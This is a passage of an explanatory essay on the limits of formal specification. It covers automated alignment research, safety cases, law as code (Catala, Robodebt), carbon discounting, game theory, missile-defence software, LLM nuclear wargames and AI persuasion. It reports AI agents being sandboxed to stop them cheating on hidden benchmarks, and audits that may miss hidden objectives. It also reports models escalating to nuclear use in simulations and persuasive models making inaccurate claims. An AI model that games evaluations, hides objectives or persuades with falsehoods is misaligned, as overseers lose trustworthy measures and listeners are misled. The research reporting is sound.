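Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of 150 tends to look better than it is. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A chart from Anthropic makes the difference look especially large for deception, where the agents closed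 85% of the gap and humans 20%. The human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. People had already decided which failures to reduce, so the runs tested only guidance about which method to try.

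### What people had decided beforehand

People also chose the benchmarks after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate. They picked models that showed each failure often enough to measure and had room to improve. The experiment could not include failures that nobody had noticed or that were too rare to appear in a few hundred questions. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem for future work, because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark.

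The choice of measurements affected the results too. The check on general abilities covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check used too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Abilities the check didn't cover could have fallen further.

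An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version says that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decided this, which is more accurate because people chose them and an AI model graded some of the answers.

The experiment therefore doesn't refute the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing tasks with benchmarks. Both groups could be right if agents are good at reducing measurable failures but it remains difficult to judge whether those are the failures that matter.

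A final experiment came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, the result shows that a weaker system can improve a stronger one's score, but not whether the audit would detect a hidden objective.

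### The formal parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. People can formalize its structure even if they can't formalize everything it says. Here is a very small one:

1. If the system had a hidden objective, at least one of the tests would have revealed it.
2. No test revealed one.
3. The system will not acquire a hidden objective after the tests.

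If an argument concludes that an AI system will have no hidden objective when people use it, a program can check that this conclusion follows from the premises and that each premise has some evidence attached.

A program can also check how the doubts add up. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the chances for each, however they are correlated. Suppose premise 1 rests on the two tests that each miss a fault 10% of the time. Even if the developer doesn't know how their errors are related, both tests miss it at most 10% of the time. If premises 2 and 3 have a 1% and a 3% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 14% chance of being wrong. This is a sound over-approximation, but like others it can be too loose to be useful. For example, adding eight more tests with the same miss rate would not lower the bound.

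To get a tighter figure, the developer has to say how the errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to do this with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of which events depend on which, with probabilities attached. If the network shows both tests depending on one theory with a 4% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example, a program can calculate that both miss a fault 4.4% of the time. But if the tests also share an assumption that is missing from the diagram, the answer will be too low. Someone also has to supply the 4%, and the 3% for premise 3, and the argument would still pass a checker if they entered 0.003% instead.

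Some rules about how researchers work are easier to formalize. Chen and colleagues kept the hidden benchmark under a separate user account, so the operating system stopped the agents from reading it. Their evaluator also scored only programs that had not changed since approval. Both rules are safety properties, like seL4's access policy. They prevent some forms of cheating but don't ensure that the benchmark is well chosen.

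Resolution hopes to prove more about the systems themselves, namely that with enough training and data, a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. Such theorems exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about training that real systems may not strictly satisfy. It would then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It expects that further experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

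## Public policy: applying written rules and choosing aims

Public policy divides in a similar way to the alignment experiments, in which people chose which failures to measure and AI agents then tried to improve the scores. A parliament decides which families should receive a benefit, and an agency then calculates how much to pay each one. A program can do most of the agency's calculations because a written rule about money is already close to an algorithm. Parliament's decision is much harder to formalize because people disagree about what the benefit is for.

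### Turning a statute into a program

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for laws that describe a calculation, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits. Errors in software that applies such rules can do a lot of harm. A French military payroll system, which had to handle 174 bonuses and allowances, paid some soldiers' families three cents.

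The main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. Under the general rule, the seller must have owned the home, and lived in it, for at least two of the last five years, and the tax-free amount is at most $250,000. A later paragraph raises this limit to $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly if at least one of them meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the last two years. Further exceptions follow, including one for widows and widowers.

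Programmers usually deal with special cases first, but statutes start with the general rule and may not reach an exception until pages later. Catala follows the order of the statute, so each paragraph of law can sit next to its code. To find a value such as the limit, the program looks at the exceptions:

- If none applies, it uses the general rule.
- If exactly one applies, it uses that exception.
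- If two or more apply and neither has priority, it stops and reports a conflict.

Suppose a couple sells their home at a profit of $400,000. Under the general rule, $150,000 would be taxable, but if they meet the conditions for couples, they owe no tax on the profit. Now suppose Congress added a limit of $300,000 for homes damaged by floods, without saying whether it overrides the limit for couples. If this couple's home had been damaged by a flood, both exceptions would apply and the program would stop. Stopping would be correct because Congress would not have decided which limit applies. *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing Catala programs, notes that real laws can contain contradictory exceptions or omit some situations.

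Writing the code also forces people to settle details that a reader might overlook. Catala has no built-in length for a year, so the programmer has to look up what "two years" means in section 121. The regulations define it as 730 days, even if one of the years is a leap year. The periods of ownership and residence don't have to overlap, so someone could rent a flat for two years, buy it, move out, and sell it two years later with the exemption. With tax lawyers' help, Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions to encode about 15% of the section, including the most common exceptions.

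They also encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. Their program agreed with the official online simulator in every test they could compare. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, even though the law exempts them. The tests had not revealed this error, which the simulator's developers then fixed.

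Merigoux and colleagues proved that the most delicate step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. Nobody can prove that the Catala code matches the statute, because the statute is in English or French, so lawyers have to compare the two. In a small trial, 18 law students with no programming experience read the code for the start of section 121, where the researchers had planted an error in the code by reversing a "less than or equal to" sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging because the students had received only a two-hour introduction, and experienced tax lawyers would probably do better. Still, the trial suggests that people may approve a faulty specification even when the law is beside it.

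The program also needs facts. If someone divides their time between a flat and a cottage, a person has to judge which is the main home before the program can count the days.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a precise formula but often lacked the income data that the formula required. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. But the department often had only the tax office's figure for their annual income, so it divided that by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

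Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $200. She owes nothing. But her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by $400 a fortnight. The department would therefore claim 13 × $400 = $5,200.

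From the annual figure alone, a sound over-approximation would put the debt anywhere from $0 to $6,500. The student would owe nothing if she earned all the money while off the benefit, and the full $6,500 if she earned at least $1,200 in every fortnight on it. That range might justify asking for her payslips, but not demanding $5,200. The department did ask people for evidence, but it used the average if they sent none. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from replying.

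*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. A summary of the Commission's report says the government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at $1.2 billion. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's final report as calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

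A Catala program stops if a value it needs is missing, so a faithful encoding of the law would have stopped at the missing fortnightly incomes. However, officials could have entered averages instead, and the program would have accepted them. Better software might not have helped, because the department already had good reason to doubt its method. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging while the scheme was running.

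### Wicked problems

Choosing a rule raises different difficulties from applying one. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that social policy problems are "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems of science. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, each of which removes something a formal specification needs. France's family benefit illustrates these properties. The state created it in the early 1930s to encourage people to have more children, but a 2015 reform reduced it for wealthy families, which makes more sense if the aim is to help those in need.

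Four of the properties of a wicked problem prevent any settled statement of it: it has no definitive formulation, it may be a symptom of another problem, people can explain it in several ways, and nobody can list all the possible solutions. For example, a low birth rate may be a symptom of expensive housing or of employers who penalise mothers. Depending on which explanation they accept, people will want more flats or new employment laws, and a specification for a cash benefit includes neither.

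Three properties of policy problems prevent anyone from verifying that a solution is correct: solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, no test of them is immediate or final, and the work has no clear end. If births rise after the government increases the benefit, they might have risen anyway, and the effects on the children will continue for decades.

The other three mean that planners can't safely test a solution first. Every attempt has lasting consequences, every problem is essentially unique, and planners are responsible for the harm they cause. If the next government abolishes the benefit, a couple who had a third child because of it can't reverse that decision.

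The main criticism of the label "wicked" is that it covers problems that differ greatly in how wicked they are. Choosing the age at which a benefit stops is much easier than deciding whether the state should encourage births at all. Governments can try some policies in a few regions first. Calling all these problems wicked may discourage people from formalizing the parts they could. Defenders can accept that wickedness is a matter of degree, as Simon did with structure, and still reply that some of the properties matter more than others. A regional trial might show that one version of the benefit raises births by 2% and another reduces child poverty by 5%. People would still have to decide which result they prefer, and Rittel and Webber argue that there is no objective definition of equity to settle it.

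### The social cost of carbon

Governments sometimes try to express such judgements as a single number. The social cost of carbon is the harm, measured in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If a regulation costs less than this for each tonne it prevents, its benefits exceed its costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates the number in four steps. It projects population, income and emissions, models the effect on the climate, estimates the damage, and converts future damage into today's money.

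The last step uses a discount rate. At a constant rate r, damage of D dollars in t years counts today as

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

For $1,000 of damage in 100 years, this gives $85 at a rate of 2.5%, $138 at 2.0% and $226 at 1.5%. EPA's rates vary over time, so its calculation is more complicated, but the starting rate has a similar effect on its estimates (in 2020 dollars per tonne):

| Starting rate | Emitted in 2020 | Emitted in 2030 | Emitted in 2050 |
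|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $140 | $200 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $230 | $310 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $380 | $480 |

A regulation that prevented emissions in 2020 at a cost of $150 a tonne would be worthwhile at a discount rate of 2.0% but not at 2.5%. A certificate can confirm that the arithmetic is correct, but it can't determine which discount rate to use.

EPA uses a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

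r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. The remaining term, ρ, discounts people's welfare merely because it comes later. If g is 1.5% and η is 1, setting ρ at 0.5% gives a rate of 2.0%, and setting it at zero gives 1.5%. EPA chose its values to match market interest rates, which have the advantage of being observable. But interest rates mostly reflect what people want to do with their own money, and whether they also reflect what people owe to those born in 2100 is a moral question.

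Earlier administrations chose different discount rates. From 2010, official estimates used rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. From 2017 to 2020, the EPA used 3% and 7% and tried to count only damage within the United States. At 7%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $1.15 today.

The models behind these estimates also have gaps. EPA's report leaves out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, which amounts to valuing it at zero, so the agency thinks its figures are probably too low. Technology Networks' *Accounting for Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles Economic Cost of Climate Change* describes a study in which adding harm to the oceans raised one estimate from $51 to $97.20 a tonne. Research can narrow these gaps, but it can't determine how much weight people should give future generations.

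The federal government has largely stopped using the social cost of carbon. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the White House told agencies not to put a price on climate damage unless their governing statutes plainly required it. In the memo, quoted by Argus Media, the White House said that such cases would be "few to none" and that the uncertainties were too great. Some states still use a figure. WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026) reports that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, puts it at $262 a tonne, which a critic at the Jefferson Forum calls a made-up number.

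Leaving a value out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule because it left out the value of cutting emissions, which the court found uncertain but "certainly not zero". When EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it estimated savings of more than $1.3 trillion but did not estimate the costs to health and the environment, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

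### Voting on the rate

A government could ask people what discount rate they want instead of taking it from the market. ARIA lists the general problem of eliciting and combining preferences among the open challenges in its work on guarantees, because a specification reflects choices about acceptable risks and trade-offs. It is interested in methods that help the people affected deliberate and bargaining methods that combine their preferences.

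Voting can work quite well for choosing a single number. Suppose a third of citizens want 1.5%, a third want 2.0% and a third want 2.5%, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own choice. Then 2.0% beats either of the others by two to one. The median choice always does well in such votes, and it is hard to manipulate. If the government averaged the answers instead, the first group could claim to want 0%, which would lower the average from 2.0% to the 1.5% they really want. The same false claim would leave the median at 2.0%.

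Voting is less reliable when the options don't lie on a line. Suppose three equal groups rank a carbon tax, subsidies for clean energy, and sea walls:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Tax | Subsidies | Sea walls |
| Group 2 | Subsidies | Sea walls | Tax |
| Group 3 | Sea walls | Tax | Subsidies |

Two of the three groups prefer the tax to subsidies, two prefer subsidies to sea walls, and two prefer sea walls to the tax. Whichever policy the government chooses, two thirds of citizens would prefer the same alternative.

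In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. If there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
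- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem rules out a universal method that works from rankings alone. It doesn't rule out voting on the discount rate if we assume that people prefer rates closer to their own, because that assumption excludes the troublesome rankings. It also doesn't apply directly to methods that take account of how strongly people feel, such as bargaining. But these methods need a way to measure strength of feeling, and bargaining also requires someone to choose what happens if the parties fail to agree, which affects what each will accept.

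Somebody also has to decide who votes. Most people whom today's emissions will harm in 2120 are not yet born, and many will live outside the country setting the rate. A vote among current citizens can show how much they care about those people, but not what those people would have wanted.

If citizens do accept a method, a program can check that the official rate is the median of the ballots. Like the biosafety board's signature on a DNA sequence, this would show that the right people made the decision, but not whether the decision was good.

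### What certified advice could claim

A disputed 2025 report for the US Department of Energy describes estimates of the social cost of carbon as "if-then" statements. Robson quotes this description in *#DoEDeepDive*, a newsletter critical of climate policy. He means it as a criticism, but it also fairly describes what a certificate could establish, which is that an estimate follows from its assumptions.

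Suppose an AI system advises a town to spend $100,000 on a sea wall that will prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years. The system can prove only that the wall is worthwhile at any constant discount rate up to 2.3%, because the benefit is ten times the cost and 1.023¹⁰⁰ is about 9.7. The council only has to decide whether its rate is above or below 2.3% and whether it believes the engineers' estimate of the damage.

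Sometimes people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a discount rate. On EPA's figures for 2020, a regulation costing $100 a tonne is worthwhile at all three rates, and one costing $400 is worthwhile at none of them. The choice of rate matters only for costs between $120 and $340. If EPA is right that its figures are too low, counting the missing damage could make even the $400 regulation worthwhile, while the $100 regulation would still be worthwhile.

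Advice about an existing rule could be more definite, as long as it included its inputs. A certified debt notice would state the version of the rule, the income used for each fortnight and the source of each figure. The Australian student's notice would have listed an income of $1,000 for fortnights when she earned nothing, and she could have seen the mistake at once.

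## Strategy against opponents

Rivals in a contest usually have a clear goal, which is to win, but the result depends on their opponent's choices as well as their own. If the rules limit the opponent to a known list of moves, it can be possible to prove how well a strategy will do, but generals and company directors don't have a list of every move their opponents could make.

### A small game with a certificate

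Two players each choose heads or tails in secret and then show their choices. The second player pays the first the amount in the table, and a minus sign means that the first player pays.

| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 2 | −1 |
| First player: tails | −1 | 1 |

A first player who always chose heads would lose 1 every round to an opponent who noticed. Suppose the first player instead chooses at random, with a 40% chance of heads. The average result per round is then:

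- 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 if the opponent chooses heads
- −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 if the opponent chooses tails

The first player therefore wins at least 0.2 per round on average, even if the opponent knows about the 40%. No strategy guarantees more, because the opponent can also choose heads 40% of the time. Heads then earns the first player 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and tails earns −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The two strategies form a certificate that the game is worth exactly 0.2 per round to the first player, which a checker can verify with only four sums, two for each strategy. This is the same duality used to prove that a power schedule was the cheapest.

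In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that such a pair of strategies exists for every two-player game that has a finite number of moves and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The calculation covers everything the opponent can do, so nobody has to predict what the opponent will do.

### Poker and its limits

The same kind of guarantee exists for a game that people play for money. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes is "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has strategies that achieve its value from the opening position. "Essentially" means that the strategy might fall slightly short of that value against a perfect opponent, by a bounded amount. The paper also proves that the dealer has a substantial advantage.

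Heads-up limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁴ situations that a player can tell apart. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that finding its strategy for the game took 4,800 processors 68 days. A program can check the strategy by calculating the most that any opponent could win against it.

This guarantee weakens with a third player, because two players can cooperate against the other. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. Any two can split the money and leave the third with nothing, so no strategy guarantees anyone more than $0.

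It also weakens when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two drivers meet on a road with no rule about which side to take. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. But a driver who doesn't know what the other will do can guarantee only a 50% chance of passing safely, by tossing a coin to choose a side. A certificate can show that "both keep left" is an equilibrium, meaning that neither driver gains by changing sides alone, but a driver who keeps left still isn't safe if the other keeps right. Nuclear crises are partly like this, since each side wants to gain at the other's expense but neither wants a war that destroys them both.

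### A move that nobody listed

Suppose the opponent in the heads-or-tails game has a third option, to snatch three coins from the first player's pile. The first player then loses 3 whatever they chose, so the guarantee of 0.2 no longer holds. If the opponent snatches the coins in one round out of 16, the first player's average falls to (15 × 0.2 − 3)/16 = 0.

The original proof still holds for a game with two moves, but the opponent is playing a different game. This is a model gap, like the wet leaves that lengthened the train's stopping distance, but it is harder to guard against because an opponent deliberately looks for moves that the model left out. The modeller could allow for an unknown move that makes the first player lose up to 3, but the proof would then guarantee only that the first player's average loss is at most 3 per round, which is too weak to be useful.

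### Parnas against missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) aimed to shoot down attacking missiles and needed software to run the battle. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, resigned from a panel advising the project on computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argued that nobody could ever trust this software.

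Much of Parnas's case concerned enemy moves that nobody could list in advance. The software had to tell warheads from decoys, but their characteristics would be unknown before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. The enemy would also destroy or disrupt part of the defence, and nobody could predict which parts would still work. Engineers normally design software with strict deadlines for the heaviest load it might face, but for SDI, Parnas wrote, "We cannot even predict the 'worst case' with any confidence." Designers therefore had no sound over-approximation of the conditions the software might face.

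Testing would not be enough, because no test before a nuclear war would be realistic. Parnas noted that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile attack would be over before programmers could make such repairs.

Parnas also did not think proof could help, because there was no specification to prove the software against. If someone wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete.

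### How the argument stands

According to a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) from John McCarthy's files, the journal *Science* reported Parnas's view that the goal was unattainable because of "inherent limitations in software reliability". Another draft in the files, *Computing for SDI* (1985), replies that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Its author says he doesn't know about the other parts of SDI, such as the radar.

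The reply is right about verification, and one of Parnas's arguments is now out of date. He said the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while the proof of the seL4 kernel covers about 10,000. But the more basic problem was the missing specification, and larger proofs don't supply it.

Another reply at the time was that programming errors had caused far fewer of the space programme's failures than hardware had. That is evidence that careful teams can write reliable software for a hostile environment, but a spacecraft doesn't face an enemy who designs decoys to fool it.

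The panel that Parnas had left concluded later in 1985 that the software was feasible if the defence consisted of loosely connected parts. Engineers could then test the parts separately, and the loss of a few would not stop the rest. This answers his worry about damaged equipment well, but his worry about decoys less well, because an unfamiliar decoy might fool every part in the same way.

Supporters of missile defence could also lower the goal. If an enemy launches 1,000 warheads and the defence stops 95% of them, 50 still arrive, so nuclear weapons are far from obsolete. But an enemy who can't tell which 50 will get through may decide not to attack. Against a few missiles of a known type, engineers can write a useful specification and test it with real interceptors. Parnas's argument holds for Reagan's goal, but it doesn't show that every missile defence is useless.

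### What wargame scores measure

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five language models each ran simulations of eight imaginary countries over 14 days, choosing the countries' actions from a list of 27. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Readers need to know how the researchers scored the games to interpret such results.

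In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a lie, and secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

However, the rules rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards the side that chose the more aggressive action, roughly in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead in territory won the game outright. Casualties didn't count towards victory. A model that never conceded may have lacked restraint or understood how to win. The results also depended on the scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played without a deadline but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges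 that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asking each question five times with the options shuffled. In a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. These figures aren't comparable with the 95%, which is a share of whole games with many choices in each. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, so a single answer is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave.

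The benchmark has no correct answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, but Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate and that their design can't show whether they are. A rate of 8% is therefore not necessarily better than 23%.

In many wargames, a referee decides whether each move succeeds. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much AI referees affect the outcome. In its game, players state their odds of success, the referee turns them into a target number, and the move succeeds if a 20-sided die rolls that number or higher. If a player claims a 60% chance, for example, the referee might set the target at 9. A stricter referee might set it at 12, so rolls of 9, 10 and 11 would fail.

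Epstein kept the rolls the same for 378 moves and had two AI models judge them repeatedly. When the referee could only adjust a target from the rulebook, a second run by the same model changed 3–6% of the outcomes. When the referee set the target freely, a second run changed 14–16%. A panel of four AI referees reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 moves, but the total number of successes changed by only 8, so comparing totals would miss most of the disagreement. The preprint measures the referees' consistency but not their accuracy, and a referee could be perfectly consistent by rejecting every move.

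### Scores in business strategy

Business simulations also have a scoring rule, which someone had to choose. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models run a battery company in a simulation that business schools use. The models had to balance profits from the existing product against investment in a new technology over several periods. According to the *BBB Benchmark* page, the researchers disguised all identifying terms so that the models couldn't rely on having read about the exercise. A high score still shows only that a model did well in a market whose behaviour the simulation's designers decided.

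Testing models against real outcomes avoids that problem. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in the draft *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models to predict which of 30 new technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the fundraising was still under way. The best model ranked about 79% of pairs of projects correctly, and the best human forecaster roughly 60%. But the study tested prediction, and the projects didn't change their plans in response to the forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues list settings where competitors react as a subject for future research.

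None of these scores defines a good strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by the editors of a special issue on the subject, urges scholars to define good strategizing "precisely enough to be encoded, tested, and refined". It warns that otherwise people in other fields will build thinner definitions into the tools managers use.

### Limits on one's own side

People can still specify parts of a strategic task, mostly by restricting what their own side may do. Suppose a navy uses an AI system to direct warships that escort merchant ships past a rival's coast. Officers could set four conditions:

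- **Force limit:** at most four warships are within 20 km of the coast at any time.
- **Budget:** the system spends at most $30 million.
- **Prohibited actions:** no ship fires at any position on a list of protected sites.
- **Authorization:** no ship fires at all without orders signed by two named officers.

These are safety properties, and a gatekeeper could check every order against them. They mostly concern the navy's own actions, so checking them doesn't require predicting the rival. A company could restrict an AI system that bids in auctions in the same way, with a maximum bid, a ban on contacting other bidders and a requirement that a director sign for large sums.

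But a fleet that stayed in port would meet all four conditions. The list of protected sites may also be out of date, and a program that compares coordinates can't detect whether a building has become a hospital.

Authorization takes time too. If a missile travelling at 300 m/s appears on radar 30 km away, the crew has 100 seconds to respond, which may not be enough time to get two signatures. The officers could make an exception for self-defence, but the system would then have to recognise an attack. Recognising an attack is like recognising a pedestrian, except that the rival may be trying to disguise the missile.

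An opponent can also exploit a limit. Suppose that in the heads-or-tails game, without the coin-snatching, a rule allows the first player to choose heads at most 20% of the time. An opponent who knows this can always choose heads, which turns a winning game for the first player into a losing one, with an average of at best 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where its opponents escalated after learning that it would show restraint. A navy may still want the limit, because winning this encounter may matter less than avoiding a war.

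Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A gatekeeper could enforce a rule that every launch needs a human signature. But Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that decision-makers receive. If a model offers an officer three options, all of them strikes, the officer's signature on one of them would still satisfy the rule.

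## Persuasion and open conversation

In any conversation, as when advising an officer, a language model acts only through what the other person reads and believes. The same sentence can affect two people in opposite ways. "Smoking will probably kill you" may persuade one patient to quit and make another so anxious that she lights a cigarette and avoids the clinic. A checker would receive the same text in both cases. The family's eulogy had this problem too, but a eulogy is finished before anyone hears it. In a conversation the listener replies and the system adapts, so a specification would have to cover how the listener's mind changes over many turns.

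### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without knowing which, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved listeners, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

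| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI system would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

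The coached debaters did as well as the AI systems only when the researchers restricted the AI systems to messages of roughly human length and speed. Without that restriction, the AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with one of 18 professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p compared with the same baseline.

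Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The listeners were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, so the results don't show that an AI system would be more persuasive than a patient's own doctor.

### Persuasion and accuracy

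An earlier study found that the changes that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to persuade. But for one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

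The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims matters more, and a system that makes a great many claims gets more wrong. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

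A rule against false claims would protect listeners from misinformation but might leave a system about as persuasive as before. Listeners' impressions are also a poor test of whether a system has obeyed the rule.

### Four definitions of manipulation

Suppose a doctor truthfully tells a patient that smoking is likely to kill him and urges him to stop. Now suppose a seller tells a customer that a sofa's current price is only available until midnight, although the seller has no plans to change it. A good definition of manipulation should cover what the seller does but not what the doctor does.

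Both are trying to change what someone does, so intent doesn't separate them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a four-part test of whether an AI system aims at an outcome: it could have acted differently, it can recognise the outcome, it predicts that its action will lead there, and the outcome is to its advantage. A chatbot in the doctor's place could meet all four conditions if its developers had rewarded it for every patient who quit. The test distinguishes planned from accidental influence, but a checker would need to know what the system predicts, which isn't in the transcript. A chatbot that had copied "ends at midnight" from old advertisements without predicting anything also wouldn't meet the test.

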